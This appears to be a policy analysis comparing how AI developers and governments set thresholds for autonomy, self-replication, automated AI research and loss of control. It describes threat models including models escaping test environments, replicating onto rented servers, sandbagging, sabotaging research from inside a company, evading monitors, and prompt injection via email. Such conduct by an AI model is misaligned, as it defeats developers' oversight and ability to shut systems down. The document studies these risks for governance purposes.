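These examples are better suited to automated research than to replication. Skill at repairing software would help a model install itself on a new machine, but a high SWE-bench score doesn't establish that the model could pay for the machine, obtain its own weights or keep a copy running. A realistic simulation would have to make an agent do all of this in sequence, inside an environment it couldn't leave.

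The Forum acknowledges some limits of testing. A model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Testers usually examine one model at a time and may miss what several can do together. Both problems are serious for agents, because their abilities depend heavily on their tools and companies increasingly run them in groups. Developers also have to check for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms. This matters more for autonomy than for most subjects, because a model inclined to evade human control would have a reason to hide what it can do.

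In its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum described "advanced autonomous behavior threats" as "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment. The term covers two possibilities. An AI system might use its abilities against human intentions, perhaps in pursuit of goals that emerged during training, or AI systems might improve themselves too fast for other safeguards to keep up. The definition doesn't mention replication, though a system acting against human intentions could try it.

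The Forum found an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour, weapons and cyberattacks, but it reported only that every member's framework covered "two or more" of the three. By February 2026 all the members covered cyberattacks, so a member that also covered weapons would fit the Forum's description even if its framework didn't mention autonomy.

The same report discusses what a company should measure a model's risk against. The company can compare the model with the state of the world on some past date, such as 2023 (a fixed baseline), or count only the danger that the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere (a marginal baseline). The Forum worries that marginal comparisons permit "risk creep", because many small increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one. With a fixed baseline, however, a careful company may fall behind less careful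 rivals.

Marginal comparison makes some sense for weapons advice, since a terrorist who can't get help from one chatbot can try another. It makes much less sense for replication. If one company's model has already escaped onto the internet, a second escaped model is an additional problem, because the first escape doesn't give anyone a way to shut down the second model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) surveys the controls that members use or are researching, and their known weaknesses. It covers controls on models and the systems around them, such as classifiers and user monitoring, but leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. That is a large omission for autonomy, because a company's internal rules determine who may give an agent access to its servers and who can order a shutdown.

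The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) contains the clearest agreement on autonomous action. Members' cyber thresholds tend to be met either when a model can give an unskilled person enough help to carry out a sophisticated attack, or when an AI system can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum reports general consensus that the second ability calls for additional safeguards, because such a system could attack many targets at once and operate continuously.

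Firms still disagree about details such as how much help is "significant" and what counts as a well-protected target. The report also focuses on people who misuse models. Under its approach, companies identify who might attack, what skills the attacker has and which steps of the attack AI would make easier. This doesn't fit the July 2026 incident well, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company without needing an outside criminal to choose the target. Still, safeguards against autonomous hacking would also help prevent replication, since a model could break into computers to find somewhere to run.

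The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) gives the most specific advice on permissions. Much of it concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden instructions for an email assistant to collect private messages and forward them. The attack works because the assistant can read material from strangers, see private data and send messages to the outside world. The Forum describes a proposal to deny an agent at least one of these three abilities, for instance by letting it send email only to approved addresses.

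The Forum recommends giving agents only the access they need and having a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. It recognises that people may tire of approving requests and click through them, which would give an "illusion of oversight". Groups of agents make the problem worse because they work in parallel and produce too much for a person to check item by item.

This advice is sensible and would limit the damage an agent could do, whatever the cause. But the Forum presents the brief as an overview and tells companies to weigh security against usability. The brief doesn't set a level of ability at which human approval becomes mandatory, or list any permission that no agent should have. Its main concern is an outsider hijacking an agent used for ordinary work. The Forum notes that the same measures may help when an agent misunderstands its user or acts against the user's wishes,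 but covers that case in less detail.

The Forum's publication list, which runs to the end of July 2026, contains no paper devoted to autonomy, replication or loss of control. It includes several papers on biology, one of them on thresholds, and the technical report on cyber risk. The closest to autonomy are the agent security brief and a paper on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* mentions "autonomous action and loss of control" as systemic concerns in its introduction, so the members know about the problem, but they have not yet published a shared account of how to measure it or when to stop.

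### The Paris Call

The newest joint text is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society organisations and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

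The declaration stayed open to new names, and a list published the next day in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes Sakana AI.

The Paris Call does not mention agents or replication. Its signatories do commit to writing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Unlike the Seoul commitments, this puts autonomy into a joint text that companies signed. Ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds before the French summit of February 2025, but there were still no shared limits in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

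Developers also made a concrete promise to build mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". The promise covers training and also internal deployment, which the White House testing programme never covered, so it could help against an agent that misbehaves inside a company's own systems. In the worst case, though, a model copies itself to somebody else's machines, where its developer no longer controls it, so the promise can help only before the model escapes. The declaration also doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanisms.

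| Text | Test | Publish | Limit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | New public models, with attention to self-replication and tool use | Reports on significant new models, with exceptions for dangerous details | No limit based on test results | No duty |
| Seoul company text, 2024 | Severe risks, before release and, as appropriate, during training | A safety framework and reasons for changes | Keep risk below the company's own thresholds | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below them |
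| Forum publications, 2025–26 | Descriptions of common methods | Suggestions on sharing information | Advice to restrict agents' access and require human approval | No duty |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Support outside evaluation where appropriate | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Follow standards that national authorities set or recognise | Build shutdown mechanisms, with no stated trigger |

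The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, according to Stanciuc. The complaint is fair on autonomy, because several of the relevant passages contain no commitments. Developers "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities in real time and of rigorous internal testing. The signatories as a group "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious "AI control incidents".

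Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon and xAI are missing from both published lists. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The two governments' absence weakens the declaration's most demanding commitment, which is to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted that commitment, but the US government did not join them in promising that there will be standards to follow.

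## How Anthropic and OpenAI redefined their autonomy thresholds

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides which abilities are dangerous enough to make it stop, so the limits are in the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the first two. In 2023, both treated the ability to replicate as a reason to hold a model back. Anthropic removed that trigger in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025, and both now concentrate on automated AI research. The newer thresholds describe a bigger danger but are much harder for outsiders to check.

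### Anthropic's replication test

As GovAI explains, Anthropic's first policy defined levels of capability and used the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for the safeguards each level required. Anthropic put its 2023 models at ASL-2. A model would move to ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights better and put stricter controls on the released model.

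Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model showed early signs of self-replication if it had an overall success rate of 50 percent on a list of hacking and machine-learning tasks, such as setting up a copycat of Anthropic's API. The tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, so a model might pass and still be easy for a security team to shut down.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. It tested every three months and aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

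An outsider with access to the model could have run the tasks and compared the score with the pass mark. Neither company has since published an autonomy threshold that is as easy to check. But nobody had shown that a model became dangerous at 50 percent. Anthropic later called the tasks "placeholder tasks", and it had already replaced them with other tests before it updated the policy. In the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company describes the replication trigger as an attempt to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats.

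### From replication to research

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". A model reached it by doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but the checkpoint did not require any safeguards. Anthropic explained that autonomy at the level it had first considered did not need ASL-3 protection.

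This is plausible, because an agent that can rent a server and install a program on it may still be far from able to survive a determined effort to remove it. But this supports raising the replication threshold as much as it supports dropping it. Anthropic could have specified a level of replication that would require ASL-3, but no later version of the policy does. The checkpoint also measured different abilities. A model can program well but be unable to pass an identity check or keep a copy of itself hidden, which are among the abilities UK AISI tests.

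Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for automated AI research. A model crossed it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic's stated reasons were that AI development might move faster than the company could evaluate new risks, and that a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 text, lists both autonomous research and weapons development as capabilities that require ASL-3.

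The same revision required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early. The new requirement was stricter in one respect, since a model could no longer stay below a threshold merely because someone had chosen the wrong tasks. But it also left the result to the judgement of Anthropic's own staff.

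Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the first, "AI R&D-4", if it could do all of an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had addressed them. A model would reach "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to protect the model's weights from hostile states.

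The policy defined dramatic acceleration with a calculation that also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model reached AI R&D-5 if effective compute grew, or seemed likely to grow, about 1,000-fold in one year, which is roughly two years of growth at the earlier pace (35 × 35). This threshold is demanding because doubling the *rate* of growth squares the annual multiple.

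In one small change, Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally did not depend on theft and came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. Its concern had shifted from a model that might run itself on somebody else's computers, as in 2023, to one that interfered with research inside the company by 2025.

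In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer attaches a fixed list of safeguards to each future capability level. Anthropic had found such lists too rigid, and it argued that one developer alone cannot keep the overall risk from AI low. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

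Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern autonomy. The first covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", where misaligned means having goals or habits the developer did not intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It must also be plausible that the systems could use this combination for sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI systems used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or evidence about their own safety.

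This threshold improves on the replication test in one important way, because it depends on a system's permissions as well as its ability. It could also be read to cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company, though no threshold in version 3.4 mentions replication.

At this threshold, Anthropic mostly promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

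Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases this kind of argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Others concern how well Anthropic's monitoring would limit the harm if the models were misaligned. One stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can dispute any of these claims more easily than a bare statement that a model is below the threshold, but there is no test score at which the argument fails.

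The other autonomy threshold is for automated research. In version 3.0, it referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies that it means AI progress.

The two readings are far apart, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, shows with rough arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup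 in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to very roughly ten times because the easy ideas would run out sooner. On these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be far below the threshold.

Anthropic revised the definition again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, was still working from that text on 12 November. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

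- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as before, it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Progress must be "twice as fast" as both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest pace it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year of doubled progress would bring 81-fold growth.

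The second baseline settles a question that came up inside Anthropic about whether AI crosses the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might continue at the same speed. It wants to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each gain from AI brings the next one sooner, and it admits that this has been hard to define.

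The choice has a sound reason but also a drawback. A company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff might understand much less of their own research than before. The automated research threshold would not apply to it, though the misalignment threshold might.

If the research threshold is met, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It would also systematically test how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their internal workings, and publish its findings subject to outside review.

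These plans are substantial, but they do not commit Anthropic to any particular limit on what a model may do by itself. In the long critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI policy, identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, but concedes that the policy, the roadmap and the risk reports will have some influence on what the company does.

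### OpenAI's "model autonomy" category

OpenAI (2023) published its draft framework as a "living document" and made model autonomy one of four tracked risks, with four levels:

- **Low:** the model does routine digital tasks but cannot survive by itself or improve itself.
- **Medium:** it can gather resources or make coherent plans, but it needs a person to link the steps together.
- **High:** it can do new and open-ended machine-learning work on a real company's code, of a kind that would be a significant step towards improving itself.
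- **Critical:** it can survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or escape under prevailing security, or do AI research entirely by itself.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. A model that could replicate could therefore have halted development, even if OpenAI didn't plan to sell it. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 test, the draft gave no pass mark, so an outsider would have had to decide what counted as surviving "in the wild" and how long the model had to survive.

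The scale also combined two separate dangers, a model's ability to do AI research and its ability to replicate and act on its own. A model might have one ability without the other, such as being excellent at research but having no way to pay for a server. OpenAI had a reasonable case for separating them, and did so in April 2025. It kept AI research as a tracked category called "AI self-improvement" and moved replication and long-range autonomy to a new group called "research categories".

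OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that self-improvement could bring useful capabilities sooner but also create new challenges for human control. The framework defines only two levels of this capability. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI has to tighten security when a model reaches that level.

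A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively. The framework lists two signs of this: a research agent that outperforms human scientists, and several months in which generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024.

The second sign would come very late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time, so if "several months" means three, the company would have gone through about three model generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. It could act earlier on the first sign, but the framework does not define a test for a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI's speed-up is also much larger than Anthropic's, although the two figures cannot be compared exactly because OpenAI measures the time between generations and Anthropic measures overall progress.

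The response to Critical was unfinished too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the change, pointed out that OpenAI had yet to specify the safeguards for that level. If a model reached Critical, the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. This rule is strict on paper, but it gives a company under pressure a reason to write the missing standard quickly, or to conclude that the model is still only High.

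### What a research category requires

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either too sudden to respond to or impossible to undo. It uses research categories for risks that could be severe but do not yet meet all five criteria.

For a research category, OpenAI commits to further developing its explanation of how the harm might happen, working on better measurements, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It also periodically reviews the evidence and can promote a category to tracked status. It does not have to set a High or Critical level, test each new model before release, add safeguards, or stop anything.

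Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model can earn money online, rent servers and keep a dozen copies running for a week. Under the 2023 draft, they would have had strong grounds to rate it Critical, and that rating would have required OpenAI to stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the risk. Under the 2025 framework, the same finding triggers nothing by itself. The model might still meet a tracked threshold through another skill, such as hacking into the servers, which could bring it under the cyber threshold. According to the critique, a High rating for hacking would probably also require safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used the model widely inside the company.

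OpenAI relies on this overlap. Its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities from a tracked category. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a plan, such as a cyberattack, from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI's approach assumes that the really dangerous versions of both would first show up as dangerous hacking or weapons skills.

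That may be right for some routes to replication, since stealing computing power usually takes hacking. It is less convincing for a model that pays for its servers with money it has earned or obtained by fraud. Replication also fits at least one of OpenAI's five criteria fairly well, because an escaped copy is so difficult to recall. The difficulty of measuring replication is a better reason to hesitate, but UK AISI has shown that testers can measure the separate steps, even if nobody can safely run the whole sequence outside a laboratory.

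OpenAI's change of category also removed the Low and Medium levels. In 2023, readers of OpenAI's published scorecards could see whether a model had moved from Low to Medium on autonomy. Only High and Critical remain, and neither is defined for replication, so readers have no graded scale for tracking that ability. OpenAI did promise more detail elsewhere, adding reports on safeguards to its existing reports on capabilities. An internal safety group reviews both before making a recommendation to the company's leadership.

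### Loss-of-control tiers and the promised revision

In May 2026, OpenAI brought loss of control back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for it and for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. These are the four subjects that developers are supposed to assess under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which largely explains why the framework covers them.

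OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, which it calls largely "exploratory". This graded scale is more than the 2025 framework offered on the subject, but by calling the tiers exploratory, OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as settled limits. A regulator who wanted to hold OpenAI to a limit on loss of control would have a stronger basis than in 2025, though probably not enough to show a clear breach.

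In August 2026, after the Hugging Face and Astra episodes, OpenAI announced that it would also change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite, while OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. The announcement contained no new threshold for autonomy or replication. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under the existing framework.

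The announcement did include a rule that works differently from the thresholds. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools during an evaluation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

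This rule applies to any capable model with tools, even without proof that the model can replicate. That helps with agents, because the company knows at once whether a model has tools but may argue for months about whether it could survive outside the company's control. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI itself makes the comparison with Sol.

### Whether an outsider can tell

| Text | What crosses the line | What follows | What an outsider needs to check it |
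|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | A 50 percent success rate on replication tasks | ASL-3 | The tasks and access to the model |
| OpenAI draft (2023) | Critical: replicating in the wild, escaping, or fully autonomous research | No further development unless safeguards lower the risk | Access to the model, and agreement on what "in the wild" means |
| Anthropic 2.1 (2025) | Doing an entry-level researcher's whole job; or about 1,000-fold growth in a year | ASL-3 security and a written case; at least ASL-4 security | Internal research tasks; growth figures |
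| OpenAI version 2 (2025) | High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: generations in a fifth of the time | Tighter security; a halt until standards exist | Internal data on productivity and timing |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Replacing all researchers; or doubled progress that is still accelerating | Security, logging and testing plans, with outside review | Internal progress data and forecasts |

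OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is easy to imagine but hard to test. In September 2026 the company reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). It also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

Three agents for every person may not exceed the threshold of one assistant each, because the figure counts effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than a day of a mid-career engineer's. An intern who needs well-defined tasks also sounds more junior than the engineer the threshold describes. An outsider would have to know how much OpenAI's work gained in 2026 compared with 2024 to settle the matter, and only OpenAI has the records. A controlled comparison, in which some teams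 worked without the agents for a month, would help, but the framework does not require one.

Anthropic's threshold has had a much more serious outside test. METR spent months with the company's non-public data and published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed and that they mattered.

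Even with this access, people reading the same definition reached different conclusions. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment, which covered the period up to October, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

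The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so it cannot support a yes-or-no answer about whether the company crossed the threshold. Outsiders still learned from the attempt that the company was close to it. A threshold may be more useful for this kind of warning than for determining when a duty begins.

The word "expect" in Anthropic's definition makes the threshold even harder for outsiders to check. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing the forecasts for future models, among other material. The filing did not identify the models or give a date or a figure,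 so the public cannot check its conclusion.

Anthropic's policy partly makes up for this by requiring outside review. If the company concludes that a model crosses the research threshold and publishes a heavily redacted risk report, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential details. They also comment on whether the redactions were justified. Such reviews can be critical. An earlier one, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

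But the duty begins only when Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request a review at any time. If the trust is willing to use it, this power is a useful check on a company that is slow to declare a threshold met.

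## Autonomy thresholds at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others

METR's December 2025 comparison covered ten companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one of them, Magic, had a threshold for autonomous replication. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since issued new frameworks, but none has added such a threshold.

Thresholds for automated AI research are more common. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic all have one, but they set it at very different levels and attach different consequences to reaching it.

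### Google DeepMind's three thresholds

Google DeepMind used to treat autonomy as a separate category. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary of the May 2024 text, lists it alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has no autonomy category, but it has two thresholds for automated research and one for models that might undermine human control.

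A model reaches the lower research threshold, "acceleration", if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. The definition requires the speed-up to have happened already. Google DeepMind sets internal alert thresholds to warn it earlier, but the framework doesn't give their values.

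The higher threshold, "automation", applies to a model that can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same cost. The word "any" could mean every such team or just one. If one team is enough, a model could reach the threshold much earlier by automating a small group that does routine work.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each research threshold, using the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. It recommends level 3 for acceleration, which may include preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into a whole research workflow, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. It recommends level 4 for automation, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security. A thief with enough computing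 power could use such a model to build far more capable ones quickly.

These levels are recommendations, and the company can proceed with less security if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It also writes that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This is reasonable, since guarding one model achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal, but it also gives Google DeepMind a reason not to implement level 4 alone.

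Once a model reaches either research threshold, the company needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It doesn't need one to continue training. These rules are stricter in one respect than its rules for weapons and hacking, under which the company can cite weak safeguards on a rival's model as a reason that a release adds little risk. For research and misalignment, it looks instead at how the model tends to behave and at past incidents.

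The threshold for undermining human control concerns "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it if it is good enough at working out its circumstances and getting around basic oversight that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a demanding test for the company because uncertainty about that risk is enough for a model to reach the threshold.

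Google DeepMind responds more mildly to this level, which it calls "tracked", meaning the harm may be significant but not severe. The company periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company doesn't recommend a security level or require a safety case for the tracked level. It can also accept the risk if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies.

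Version 3.0, which METR used for its comparison, had a second, higher level of this kind, labelled "illustrative". It covered models that might undermine control even while the company monitored their relevant outputs, including their written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent. This is a serious omission because version 3.1 gives chain-of-thought monitoring as its example of a safeguard, and the dropped level described the situation in which that monitoring stops working.

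In return, the lower level now has a defined process. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an overall improvement and particularly praises the tracked levels. It also finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee.

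Google DeepMind promises its full assessment before a model's first external deployment, but staff may be using the model well before then. The company does run lighter checks on versions of a model during development.

### Automated research at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets the lowest autonomy threshold of the large companies. It rates "advanced autonomy" on four levels, based mainly on how much human work a model can do alone. A model is "medium" if it can handle software tasks that would take a person a few hours. It is "high" if it can do several days' worth of varied work and recover from complex errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It is "critical" if it can automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

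Microsoft reviews a model rated at either of the top two risk levels, adds safeguards and evaluates it again to confirm that its rating has fallen to medium or low. If the company can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better methods exist. This promise to stop is more explicit than anything in Google DeepMind's framework.

It is hard to see how the rule in Microsoft's framework would work for autonomy. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without affecting its other abilities. But customers want a model that can do several days of work, and a safeguard that reduced this to a few hours would remove much of what they pay for. Microsoft could instead limit the model's permissions and argue that the risk is now medium, since the framework refers in one place to lowering the model's risk level and in another to lowering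 its capabilities. The two standards could lead to opposite decisions about the same product.

Microsoft tests models during training, before deployment and then at least every six months, so its schedule is less tied to releases than Google DeepMind's. Its rules cover another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

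Meta's position has changed the most since METR's comparison. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, adds loss of control. It treats automated research as a possible cause, because new abilities might emerge faster than the company can test for them.

Meta tests for this in two stages. A model that can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more moves on to harder tests that assess whether it can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. Meta suggests measuring acceleration by how quickly models master new public benchmarks. In each of several fields, models would have to master at least two of the latest benchmarks within six months of publication, and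 those benchmarks would have to be published within an 18-month period. Outsiders could check much of this, which they can't do with Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's definitions, but models also master benchmarks quickly when the benchmarks are too easy.

Meta changed its response to a "critical" model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", according to its framework's change log. The change is smaller than those labels suggest, because the old text required a stop only if Meta could not mitigate the risk, and the new one lets development continue only with validated safeguards. Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. A model used to count as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it generally needs only to "substantially contribute" to one. The security commitment is weaker, since Meta will protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically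 feasible and commercially practicable".

Amazon's framework, published for the Paris summit of February 2025, sets the highest threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it only by "fully automating" the work of human researchers on dangerous frontier models, from the first experiments to release.

Amazon will not deploy a model that exceeds its threshold "until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". This resembles Microsoft's promise to pause but covers only deployment. The framework also requires Amazon to protect the model's weights, though it does not limit Amazon's own use of the model, which is where a model able to automate AI research would mostly be used.

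### Deception and loss of control

Meta's second loss-of-control scenario is the failure of monitoring. Its testers give a model a main task and a competing side task to see whether it can do both. They then test whether it can identify a monitoring system and either disable or evade it. If Meta "cannot rule out" that the model has this ability, it can analyze the model further. Meta has therefore added something close to the higher threshold that Google DeepMind dropped in the same month.

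xAI (2026) names loss of control as one of four main risks in the framework that took effect on 30 June, but it publishes no level at which a model would be too dangerous. It calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". xAI will proceed only if it considers the risks acceptable, and it refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out.

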